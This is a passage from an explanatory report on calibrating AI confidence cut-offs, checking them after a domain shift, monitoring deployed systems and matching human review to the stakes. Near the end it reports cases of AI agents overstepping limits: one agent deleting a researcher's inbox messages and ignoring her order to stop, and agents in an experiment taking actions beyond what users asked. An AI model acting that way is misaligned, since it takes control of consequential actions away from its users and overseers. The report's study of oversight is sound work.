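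Larger models have a milder version of the problem. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (November 2026), Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested 25 leading open models that return a probability for each of several options, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. An application typically accepts the top option if its probability is above a cut-off. The team put matching questions to the models in 14 languages. If the translations are good, the correct answers and the base rate stay the same, so the test nearly isolates an input shift. For each model, the team chose the lowest cut-off that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English, then applied it to the other languages. The table shows averages for five of them.

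| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence from English (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Confidence fell in every language, but on average only about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong doubled from 5% to 10%, while coverage fell only from 85% to 80%. Someone watching coverage could easily have thought the threshold was still screening out enough wrong answers.

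The models also ranked answers less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.853 compared with 0.895 in English. A stricter cut-off for Tamil can bring accepted answers back to 95% accuracy, but coverage then drops to 60%. Changing the cut-off cannot correct the poorer ranking.

The damage also depended on the task. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so the scores roughly kept their meaning even though the models got worse. On safety questions in Swahili, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. A company could reuse its English cut-off for one job in Swahili without much trouble, while the same reuse in its filter for harmful content let far too much through.

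### When a better calibration figure is bad news

A low calibration error can be misleading if the system has stopped handling most of its cases. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested vision software for search-and-rescue robots on simulated pictures of a disaster arena and on photographs of the real one. For a model that labels areas of an image by what they contain, calibration error fell from 0.448 on the simulated pictures to 0.035 on the photographs, and accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%.

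Those figures cover only the pixels that the model labelled, which were 6% of pixels in the simulated pictures and 1% in the photographs. The model did well on that 1% but gave the robot no information about the rest of the scene. Its cut-off was only 0.001, so a setting that looks extremely permissive can still exclude nearly every pixel.

### Tests in which cut-offs and corrections held

Cut-offs are fairly dependable when the kind of data stays the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), on language models that can give up partway through an answer, describes using half of a test set to choose a cut-off that would make the model abstain at a target rate. On the other half, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This supports the method, but splitting one dataset in half is a much easier test than moving to a new domain.

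In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested a harder case. Their method splits a long answer into separate claims, gets a confidence score for each from the model, and replaces claims below a cut-off with vaguer ones, so an exact date of birth might become just the year. They chose cut-offs to meet various target error rates on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 subjects including astronomy and biology, and reused them on FactScore, a set of requests for biographies. The results were worse than on LongFact but stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones.

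This is evidence that a cut-off can still work when the subject changes. But the change was fairly small, because both benchmarks ask for factual prose and the same software checked the claims against Wikipedia in both. The results are also averages over five models, which can be close to the target even if individual models missed it in opposite directions.

Corrections to the scores can transfer as well. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote models' answers with phrases such as "probably" so that the confidence they expressed matched how likely they were to be correct. They fitted a correction on one of three question sets and applied it to the other two, using three confidence scores. Averaged over five models, calibration error fell for every pair of sets, by between 12% and 62%. In some cases a correction from another set worked better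 than one fitted on the same set. With a score based on agreement between repeated answers, a correction from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reduced the error on MMLU's exam questions by 62%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own correction.

Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the models being overconfident on all three question sets, so a correction that lowered confidence on one also helped on the others. Where the overconfidence was slight, data from that set gave only a weak signal, and a correction learned from a set with more obvious overconfidence could work better.

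The robot tests fit this explanation. A second model, which classifies types of ground, was overconfident in both simulation and reality. A correction fitted on simulated pictures reduced its calibration error on photographs from 0.403 to 0.071. The model that labelled only 1% of pixels was overconfident in simulation but nearly always right about the few real pixels it labelled. One correction lowered its confidence in those labels and raised its calibration error from 0.035 to 0.642.

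These successes concern calibration, but a cut-off also needs scores that rank correct answers above incorrect ones. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, the original scores had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Better calibration would give a reader a more accurate impression of how reliable the answers were overall, but an operator would still struggle to decide which ones to check.

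The choice of score also matters. Zollo and colleagues trained a small predictor on a model's internal state to estimate whether a second attempt would give the same answer, then moved it between languages, between maths datasets and between sets of general questions. After these moves, its average calibration error was 0.110, compared with 0.175 for the model's unadjusted word probabilities. Rescaled word probabilities were the best calibrated of the methods when the data stayed the same, but after a move between maths datasets their error was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the unadjusted ones. Similarly, in the financial tests, the best error detector on filings was an older type of language model, whose AUROC fell from 0.922 on filings to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. An organisation that expects to reuse its software should therefore be wary of picking the score that performs best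 in the original domain.

The successful transfers were mostly between similar tasks, where the models made similar kinds of mistakes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for predictors that estimate confidence from a model's internal state. They transferred between datasets that call for similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and maths. However, similarity is hard to judge in advance. English and Tamil versions of the same question seem about as similar as two tasks can be, yet scores may not keep their meaning from one to the other.

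Whether a transfer counts as a success also depends on the stakes. Across all the languages in Du and colleagues' study, the English cut-off gave 92.6% accuracy instead of 95%, which means 7.4 wrong answers in every hundred instead of 5. A shop might accept the extra errors, but an organisation that could not tolerate an error rate above 5% would have exceeded its limit by almost half.

### What to check before reusing a cut-off

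An organisation needs a random sample of real cases from the new domain, and people who can identify the correct answers. Artificial cases may be too easy. Du and colleagues tested models on two Tamil translations of an English reading test, one by people and one by a language model. The models scored 15.3 points below their English result on the human translation but only 6.2 points below it on the machine translation, so relying on the machine translation would have underestimated the drop by more than half.

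A good first test is whether both domains define a correct answer the same way, because this needs little data and can be enough to rule out reusing the old scores. People who know the new domain can label a few dozen cases and compare their labels with those the old rules would give. If the labels differ, the old scores measure the wrong thing, and the software needs new rules or new training before anyone chooses a threshold.

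The next step is to run the software on the new cases and compare its coverage, and the spread of its scores, with the old domain. A large change means that the inputs or the base rate have shifted. If coverage collapses, someone else must handle most of the cases, however accurate the software is on the rest. But steady coverage is weak evidence that the scores have kept their meaning. Coverage would not change at all for the receipts, and it hardly changed in Tamil while the error rate doubled.

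The labelled sample also gives the new base rate. If this differs from the old one and the scores used to be well calibrated, the organisation can apply the odds formula and check whether the corrected scores match the labels. If they match, probably only the base rate changed. Otherwise, something else has changed too, and the formula alone won't correct the scores.

After that, the organisation should compare scores with accuracy in several bands, especially just above the cut-off and at the very top. If the system is right on about 90% of cases scoring around 0.90, and accuracy rises further at higher scores, the old cut-off is reasonable to reuse where the stakes are the same. If accuracy is too low but still rises with the score, recalibration should help. If accuracy falls in the top band, as it did on financial news, a higher cut-off could lower accuracy among the cases that pass,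 and the organisation should check top-band cases until it finds the cause.

The sample size limits what this test can establish. Among 300 accepted cases, an error rate of 5% would produce about 15 errors and a rate of 10% about 30, so a sample of that size can reveal a failure like the one in Tamil. But even 300 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of 1%, which is far too high for the payments or drug doses.

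Finally, the organisation should check the ranking by measuring how many errors remain as the cut-off rises, and how many cases the software still handles. If it can meet the error budget only by passing 40% of cases to people, as in Tamil, reuse may still be worthwhile if there are enough people to handle them. If the error rate hardly changes as the cut-off rises, the organisation needs a different score or different software, and a person should check every case until it has one.

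## Recalibrating on local data and monitoring the result

If the old cut-off fails these checks but the scores still rank cases well, the organisation can use its own cases to choose a new cut-off. A small sample can make a system look better than it is, so the method for choosing the cut-off has to account for chance. The organisation has to keep checking the new cut-off, because future cases may differ from the ones it sampled.

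### Choosing a cut-off from a local sample

Suppose the car-parts shop has people label 500 recent tags and will accept an error rate of up to 10%. For each candidate cut-off, it counts the tags that score at or above it and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with those counts. It picks the lowest cut-off that keeps this rate within 10%, so that the software handles as many tags as possible.

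| Cut-off | Tags accepted | Wrong tags | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 14 | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 12.2% |

The last column is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. If the true error rate at a cut-off of 0.95 were 8.6%, a sample of 250 accepted tags would contain 14 or fewer errors about 5% of the time. At any higher rate, the result would be even less likely. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that a cut-off of 0.95 meets its budget. It can't be that confident about 0.90, even though the observed error rate there is below 10%.

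The table also shows that an error budget can allow a cut-off that is too low. Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 50 tags, of which 13 are wrong. Leaving those 50 unchecked would cost £5.20 each on average, compared with £2 for a check. Yet with a much larger sample and the same error rates, 0.90 would meet the budget, because the more reliable tags above 0.95 bring the average down. The shop should therefore also look at the error rate just above the cut-off, or set its budget below the 10% that the cost formula gives for a single tag.

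Trying many cut-offs raises the chance of choosing an unsafe one. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, and the most permissive cut-off that passes may have passed only because its bound was too low. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) points out that bounds calculated one cut-off at a time give no guarantee for the cut-off someone then chooses. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two remedies. The shop can divide the 5% among its cut-offs, so that each of ten would have to pass at 99.5% confidence. Or it can test them in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the shop can only choose an unsafe cut-off if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes.

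The shop has to decide which cut-off to test first, and the order of the rest, before it looks at the results. If the first cut-off is so strict that only a dozen tags pass, the test will fail for lack of data and the search will end there.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested the strictest-first method on open language models doing jobs such as extracting names and answering factual questions. The best of three statistical bounds yielded an acceptable cut-off for only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and budget. None of those 80 exceeded its budget on held-out data from the same source. This is good evidence that the method is safe when the data stay the same, but also that it will often yield no acceptable cut-off.

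A quick calculation can show in advance the minimum number of cases people will have to handle. If a system is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the error budget for the cases it answers is α, Kotte shows that it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. For example, with 240 errors in 1,000 cases and a budget of 10%, a system that passed only its errors to people would still have to pass on 156 of them, leaving 84 errors among the other 844 cases. Real scores separate errors from correct answers less precisely, so people would also have to check many correct answers.

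### How many cases it takes

The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n accepted cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The sample is large enough if this chance is below 5% when p equals the error budget.

| Error budget | Accepted cases needed with no errors | Accepted cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
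| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

These figures are for a single cut-off at 95% confidence, and they count only cases the system accepts. If the system accepts a quarter of the cases it receives, the organisation has to label about four times as many, unless it labels only the accepted ones.

Three of these budgets match the largest chance of error worth leaving unchecked in the earlier examples: 10% for product tags, 0.1% for payments and 0.001% for drug doses. The shop could collect its 29 tags in an afternoon. A hospital whose software handles 200 doses a day would need more than four years without an error. The supplier would probably have replaced the software by then, and evidence about the old version might not apply to the new one. Pooling records with other hospitals would be faster, but it would help only if their patients and practices were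 similar, which the hospital would have to check.

The labels may not be good enough either. Pharmacists who mislabel one dose in 1,000 can't show that software is wrong on fewer than one in 100,000. Random mistakes in the labels usually make the result too cautious, because they turn correct answers into apparent errors. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of their labels at random, coverage for one model fell from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 9%. But a pharmacist who tends to agree with the software will miss its errors, which makes the bound too low.

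### When the evidence is out of reach

Higher stakes therefore require more evidence, which the hospital may be unable to get. It could run the software in the background for a trial period, with nobody acting on the output, and compare the proposed doses with those the pharmacists chose. This would put no patient at risk and would soon reveal a gross failure. If 1% of doses were wrong, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one error. But the trial wouldn't shorten the four years, and it couldn't show how staff would behave once they saw the proposals.

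The hospital could instead have a pharmacist check every dose. The software might still save time by preparing the proposal, and each check adds a labelled case, but the hospital keeps paying the £2 a dose it hoped to avoid.

Narrowing the use can be more effective, because it reduces the harm an error can do. Suppose the hospital limits the software to drugs with a wide safety margin and blocks any dose outside a fixed range, so that an uncaught error costs £2,000 instead of £200,000. The error budget then rises to 0.1%, and 2,995 doses without an error are enough to show that the software meets it, which takes two months at 50 doses a day.

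If the hospital can neither afford the checks nor narrow the use, it should not deploy the software. The 0.001% budget applies even if no pharmacist has ever met it, because it comes from deciding whether to skip a £2 check that would catch the error. Pharmacists' error rates would be the right comparison if the hospital were choosing between the software and a pharmacist. If a pharmacist's mistakes are just as costly and a second check costs just as little, the pharmacist's doses should get one too.

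### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proposed a method that needs no confidence bound. An organisation takes n labelled cases and, for each cut-off, counts the wrong answers that the system would have released. It then chooses the most permissive cut-off for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled cases and an α of 5%, the system may release up to 49 wrong answers on those cases. The method also counts the next case as an error, because its outcome is still unknown, which brings the total to 50 in 1,000. It assumes that the labelled cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same source achieves this, but a sample from last year may not if the cases have since changed. The Clopper–Pearson bound depends on a similar assumption.

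Conformal risk control guarantees only that the error rate, averaged over many possible calibration samples, is within α. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to choose a cut-off for software that outlines polyps in the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each polyp's area on average. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so if the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits came out above 10%. A hospital calibrates on only one sample, so its own average miss rate could also be above 10%.

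Unlike an error budget, the basic method also limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the system passes to people. It does this because it requires a measure of harm that never increases when the cut-off becomes stricter. The number of wrong answers released meets this condition. The error rate among accepted cases may not, as the financial-news tests showed, because a stricter cut-off can remove right answers faster than wrong ones.

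The error rate among the answers a model gives can be much higher than its error rate across all problems. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied the method to a small open model on an unfamiliar set of hard maths problems. Calibrating on problems from that set reduced wrong answers from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%, within the target of 6.5%. But the model then answered only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its answers were wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a version for the error rate among accepted answers, but its guarantee is only approximate unless the sample is very large. Anyone buying a system with a "conformal" guarantee should ask which error rate it covers, because Kotte and Salem and colleagues also use the term for methods based on upper bounds.

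### When the mix of cases changes

Salem and colleagues tested what happens when new cases stop resembling the sample. They tested three small open models on science exam questions, with an error budget of 10% and the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence. In each of 500 trials, they chose a cut-off on one half of the questions and tested it on the other.

Even with no change in the questions, the models exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials, when the target was at most 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small samples of about 586 questions, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for sample size. A likelier explanation is that they chose the most permissive of 100 cut-offs without correcting for the number they tried. Some test halves were probably also harder by chance. Raising the confidence level to 97.5% reduced one model's rate from 11% to 5.4%.

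They then chose cut-offs using equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions and tested them on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. The three models exceeded the budget in 47%, 32% and 15% of trials. The model with the worst result still had an average error rate of 9.9%, so it must have exceeded the budget by only a small amount in many of those trials. Questions were classed as hard when the model itself had low confidence, so the test's design could have caused the failures. But the models still exceeded the budget in 31% to 39% of trials when a different model's confidence determined which questions were hard.

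A single cut-off has to be a compromise between easy and hard questions. Setting a separate cut-off for each of the three difficulty levels reduced the failures to 0% of trials for two models and to 11% for the third, whose scores ranked answers poorly.

Those separate cut-offs did not guarantee that every group met its budget at once, so Salem and colleagues developed a stricter version with cut-offs for each group and for the whole set. With no change in the mix, coverage (the share of questions answered) fell from 85% to 48% for one model, from 70% to 48% for another and from 29% to 8% for the third. They also found that a single cut-off, set strictly enough to give the same coverage, protected the worst-off group about as well in five of six tests. This weakens the case for their method, because it means that most of the extra safety came from answering fewer questions. The per-group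 calibration was still useful for determining how few questions to answer, since the single cut-off was set to match its coverage.

Per-group cut-offs also need more data. If five groups equally share a 5% chance of passing an unsafe cut-off by luck, each must pass at 99% confidence. For a maximum error rate of 1%, each group then needs 459 accepted cases without an error, or 2,295 in total, compared with 299 for a single shared cut-off. A small group may never reach 459, and its members would then always have to wait for a person. An operator should therefore track each group's coverage as well as its error rate.

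Salem and colleagues also calibrated cut-offs on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, and reused them on the science questions. Two of the three models answered none of the science questions, and the third, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 29%. Calibrating it only on science questions gave much higher coverage, provided there were enough of them.

| Labelled science questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
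| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

A sample of 25 was too small to pass even if every answer was correct, because a 10% budget requires at least 29 correct answers. Combining the old questions with 500 new ones gave only 42% coverage, presumably because the old questions were harder and made the model look less reliable than it was. Using a few hundred local labels alone worked better.

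In another transfer, between two sets of factual questions, every method gave zero coverage. Salem and colleagues conclude that the two sets are incompatible, but calibrating on 500 questions from the new set alone also gave zero coverage. It is more likely that the models or their scores were too poor to meet a 10% budget.

If a cut-off stops a model from answering anything, the problem is easy to notice. In one test, a model abstained on every easy question when it used a cut-off chosen on hard ones. A cut-off chosen on easy questions would have let it answer them all with an error rate of 0.8%. A cut-off that is too lenient is more dangerous. When the same model used a cut-off from easy questions on hard ones, 23% of its answers were wrong.

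### Reweighting old cases

An organisation with few labels may still have plenty of unlabelled cases from the new domain. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such cases to reweight the old labelled data. The method converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones. Old questions that resemble new ones get more weight. If there are equal numbers of old and new questions, an old question with a 75% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The method chooses the cut-off from the weighted scores, with some extra weight added for caution.

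Lin and colleagues apply this to prediction sets, in which a model gives one or more possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. An operator could pass a question to a person whenever the set has more than one answer. But the 90% target is for all questions together, so it would not limit the error rate among questions where the model gives a single answer.

One study tested 16 open models by calibrating each on one of 17 subjects and using the result on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Without reweighting, several models missed the 90% coverage target in more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and made the prediction sets only modestly larger, but some pairs still missed the target.

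The method can fail when similar-looking questions have different answers in the new domain, as with the receipts under different tax rules. The weights would hardly change, so the software would keep a cut-off based on the wrong rules.

Reweighting also fails when few old cases resemble the new ones. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If five out of 1,000 old questions share nearly all the weight about equally, the effective sample size is about five. With a 90% target and an effective sample size below nine, the method has to include every possible answer in the set, which is safe but does nothing to narrow down the answer.

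The problem is easier when the new use involves the same groups as the old one in different proportions. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) sorts the new questions by subject, corrects the totals for known sorting mistakes and reweights the old data to match. A bank can similarly estimate its fraud rate from the share of payments it flags, after correcting for known flagging mistakes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to estimate the mix. Both methods assume that cases within each group stay the same, so neither helps with a group missing from the old data.

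If an organisation can get new labels, collecting them is usually a better use of effort than reweighting. In Salem and colleagues' transfer to science questions, reweighting without new labels raised Llama's coverage from 29% to 38%, but 100 new labels raised it to 56%.

### Monitoring a system in use

The easiest things to monitor are the scores and the share of cases that trigger an alert or go to a person. They need no labels, so they can show a change within hours. Salem and colleagues' change in the mix of questions would have been easy to spot this way, because the share of low-confidence questions rose from a third to a half. But a system can be unsafe even when these figures are steady, as the Tamil tests showed.

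Error rates are better evidence, but they often arrive late. A customer may take weeks to report a wrong payment, so last week's payments look better than last month's. The bank should compare payments of the same age, such as January's and February's after 30 days each. With medical outcomes, some patients also leave before anyone knows how they fared. Sesia and Svetnik correct for this with weights in their work on selecting cancer patients with at most a 10% risk of an adverse event within a set period. A patient who had an 80% chance of still being under observation when the event occurred counts as 1.25 patients, to stand in for similar ones who had left. This assumes that similar patients leave for reasons unrelated to their outcome, which would be wrong if the sickest patients were moving to other hospitals.

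Sometimes an organisation only sees outcomes on one side of its cut-off. The shop checks tags that score below its cut-off, so it knows how accurate those are, but nobody checks the ones above. A bank that blocks suspicious payments hears about frauds it let through, but may never find out which blocked payments were honest. If the bank recalibrates using only the payments it let through, it has no evidence about whether it could safely relax the cut-off.

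Kotte shows that if a system receives outcomes only for the cases it accepts, and the data can change in any way, no monitoring method can keep accepting cases and still guarantee to stay within the budget. A cut-off calibrated on one dataset exceeded a 10% budget in 14 of 16 transfers to another, while a monitor given the outcome of every case, including those passed to people, never exceeded it. The monitor could have achieved this by accepting very few cases, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new ones. But in two easier tests, it stayed within budget while accepting 65% to 97% of cases.

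Kotte also tested a rule that adjusts the cut-off after each outcome, using only accepted cases. It reduced failures under gradual change from 15 of 25 tests to one, but it failed in 14 of the 16 transfers. These results need some caution because the formula, as printed, lowers the cut-off after an error, which would let more cases through. This may be a misprint.

Seeing every outcome usually means checking every case, which defeats the purpose of letting the system act alone, so random audits are a compromise. Suppose a bank's software approves 10,000 payments a day without review, and a faulty update raises its error rate from 0.1% to 1%. If the bank audits 100 random payments a day, it needs about three days to be 95% sure of finding an error. By then it has made about 300 wrong payments and lost £600,000. If it audits 1,000 a day, it needs about seven hours and loses about £60,000. The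 larger audit costs an extra £1,800 a day, so it pays for itself if such faults occur more often than about once in 300 days.

For the audit to be fair, the bank must choose payments at random and keep the selection hidden from the software. It should also audit the payments it blocked, for instance by phoning a random sample of the affected customers.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

One error in an audit is weak evidence that the error rate has risen, because even at a true rate of 0.1%, 300 audited payments will include at least one error about 26% of the time. Two or more would occur only about 4% of the time, compared with 80% if the rate had risen to 1%. The bank could therefore enlarge the audit after one error and suspend automatic approval after two. If it repeats the test every few days, false alarms will add up, so it may need a stricter rule or a method designed for continuous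 checking. For drug doses, a single serious error might justify stopping.

Some changes should trigger recalibration before any errors appear. When Salem and colleagues switched one model to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but kept its cut-off, its error rate rose to 20%, twice the permitted rate. A new cut-off brought it down to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. The same prompt made the other two models more accurate at their old cut-offs, so an operator can't assume that an apparent improvement is safe for every model. Operators should also retest the cut-off when they adopt a new model version, a compressed copy of the same model or a different camera. Regulators may approve some changes to medical devices in advance, but the hospital still needs to know whether its cut-off works afterwards.

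The safest response to a trigger is to send every case to a person until someone finds the cause. Raising the cut-off is quicker but may not help, as with the faulty dosing update. After a repair, the organisation should recalibrate on fresh cases, because the system or the population has changed since the old sample was taken.

This plan only works if enough people are available to review the cases. If software normally handles 85% of cases, suspending it gives the reviewers nearly seven times as much work. An organisation that has no spare staff and can't let cases wait will be under pressure to ignore its own trigger for suspending the software. It should arrange a fallback before it lets the software act alone.

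## Matching human review to the stakes

An organisation can copy an oversight policy as easily as a cut-off. Suppose the online shop lets its software tag products all week and has someone check 100 random tags every Friday. If the hospital adopted the same policy for drug doses, a pharmacist might discover on Friday that a patient had received the wrong dose on Monday. Better scores would make such errors rarer, but the Friday check would still come too late to prevent them.

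### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve each action before it happens, monitor the system and intervene in exceptional cases, or audit a sample of its work later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common terms for the first two, a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". Four features of the domain affect which form of review will work.

| Feature of the domain | Approval before each action | Supervision with power to stop | Later audit |
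|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Suits actions that nobody can undo | Harm must build up slowly enough to interrupt | Errors must be correctable |
| Time available | The action must be able to wait | A person must notice the problem in time | The action need not wait |
| Reviewer skill | Judging a single case, often quickly | Recognising that the system is going wrong | Finding the right answer, with more time and evidence |
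| Volume | Low, unless most cases skip review | Can be high if alerts are few | Can be high, because a sample is enough |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, gave examples of how human review can vary by use in a June 2026 consultation on AI. Having a person approve every decision might suit health-insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. A chatbot could answer routine questions alone and alert a person when a customer seems frustrated. For algorithmic trading, the FSB mentions a kill switch that shuts the system down.

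It is reasonable to copy a policy when the two domains are alike in all four respects, but a single difference can make it fail. Suppose two hospitals use the same dosing software for the same drugs, with the same stakes, scores and cut-off. The first has a pharmacist on duty all night and requires one to approve every dose. The second has no pharmacist between midnight and six. If the second hospital copies the policy, patients will wait until morning for urgent drugs, or a junior doctor will approve doses that a pharmacist should have checked.

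Rules based on consequences usually carry over better than rules based on scores. "A person must approve anything irreversible" makes sense in a shop, a bank and a hospital, while "review the lowest-scoring 5%" may not. But even the rule about irreversible actions could require people to review ten cases a day in one domain and thousands in another.

Supervision depends on a working stop control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using other software) to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A stop control should therefore be built into the surrounding software rather than rely on instructions to the agent. The organisation also has to decide what should happen when the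 system is stopped. The shop can halt its tagging at any moment, but halting a drug pump halfway through an infusion might harm the patient.

Auditing only an agent's finished work is risky. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to oversee agents while they work, because an action along the way can be damaging or irreversible. Approving actions one at a time can also fail, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. For example, a bank might let an agent open customer records and send emails, but not email the records to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

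### When the reviewer misses errors

The basic review rule, which lets a system act alone above 1 − R/L, assumes that the reviewer catches every error. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of them. A check then costs R plus the average loss from missed errors, which is m × (1 − p) × L. Acting alone still costs (1 − p) × L, so it is the cheaper option when

p > 1 − R/((1 − m)L).

For the bank's payments, a check costs £2 and an uncaught error costs £2,000. The cut-off is 0.999 if the reviewer catches every error, and it falls to 0.998 if the reviewer misses half of them.

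A worse reviewer should get fewer cases, because a check that catches half the errors prevents only half the loss but still costs £2. If a payment has a 0.15% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is £3. A perfect check saves all £3, so it is worth buying, but a check that catches half the errors saves only £1.50, which is less than it costs.

The lower cut-off does not mean the payments have become safer. The table gives the expected cost for a case with 99% confidence, including the cost of the check.

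| Case | No check | Check that catches every error | Check that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | £20 | £2 | £12 |
| Drug dose | £2,000 | £2 | £1,002 |

The hospital should still buy the weak check, because it costs £2 and reduces the expected loss by £1,000. But another £1,000 of expected loss remains, and changing the cut-off can't remove it because the hospital is already checking the dose. The hospital also needs protection that doesn't depend on someone noticing the error, such as a fixed range of permitted doses.

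Another option is to add a second reviewer. If two people each miss half the errors independently, the second catches half of what the first missed. For a payment, this second check is worth paying £2 for when the original chance of error is above 0.4%. But if both reviewers see the software's answer before forming their own, they may well miss the same errors, and then the second check is worth much less.

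Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. If they wrongly block 1% of good payments and each mistake costs £50, that adds about 50p to the cost of every check. With m still at 0.5, the cut-off falls again, to 0.9975.

These figures depend on the reviewers as well as the software. A clerk who spots nine in ten wrong product tags may spot far fewer wrong payments, so an organisation should measure m again in the new domain, even if it keeps the same staff.

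### How many cases reviewers can handle

Suppose the bank's software processes 10,000 cases a day. One cut-off sends 5% of them (500) to reviewers, and a stricter one sends 30% (3,000). At three minutes per case, the looser cut-off requires 25 hours of review a day and the stricter one requires 150. If a person can review carefully for six hours a day, the bank needs five reviewers for the looser cut-off and 25 for the stricter one.

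If a bank adopts the stricter cut-off but keeps its five reviewers, they will have 36 seconds per case. Reviewing that quickly could let more errors through than the looser cut-off did, as in the following example, which uses invented miss rates.

| | 5% sent to review | 30% sent to the same staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 500 | 3,000 |
| Time for each | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Errors among them | 40 | 50 |
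| Share of errors missed | 20% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 32 | 20 |

If the reviewers don't rush, each day they finish about 600 cases and the queue grows by 2,400. Customers then wait longer every day, and the cost of a check doesn't include that harm.

The stricter cut-off also makes errors rarer among the cases people see, because the extra cases are ones the software was more confident about. In the example, errors fall from 8% of the cases people see to under 2%. Rare errors are harder to spot even when there is plenty of time. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures for an object, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed the object 7% of the time when half the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did.

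More accurate software can therefore make its reviewers less reliable. Reviewers may also lose practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". If software does a job well for years, the people who are supposed to take over when it fails have had few chances to do the job themselves.

### Experiments on people overseeing AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another had a model review them. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow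 such actions, forbid them or make the agent ask first.

The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than having people decide on each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so many decisions came back to them anyway, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan's totals imply that this group blocked about 40% of overreach, while people who decided on each action blocked about 60%. So m was about 0.4 even in the better of these two groups. Errors were not rare in this study, since more than a third of the agent's actions were wrong.

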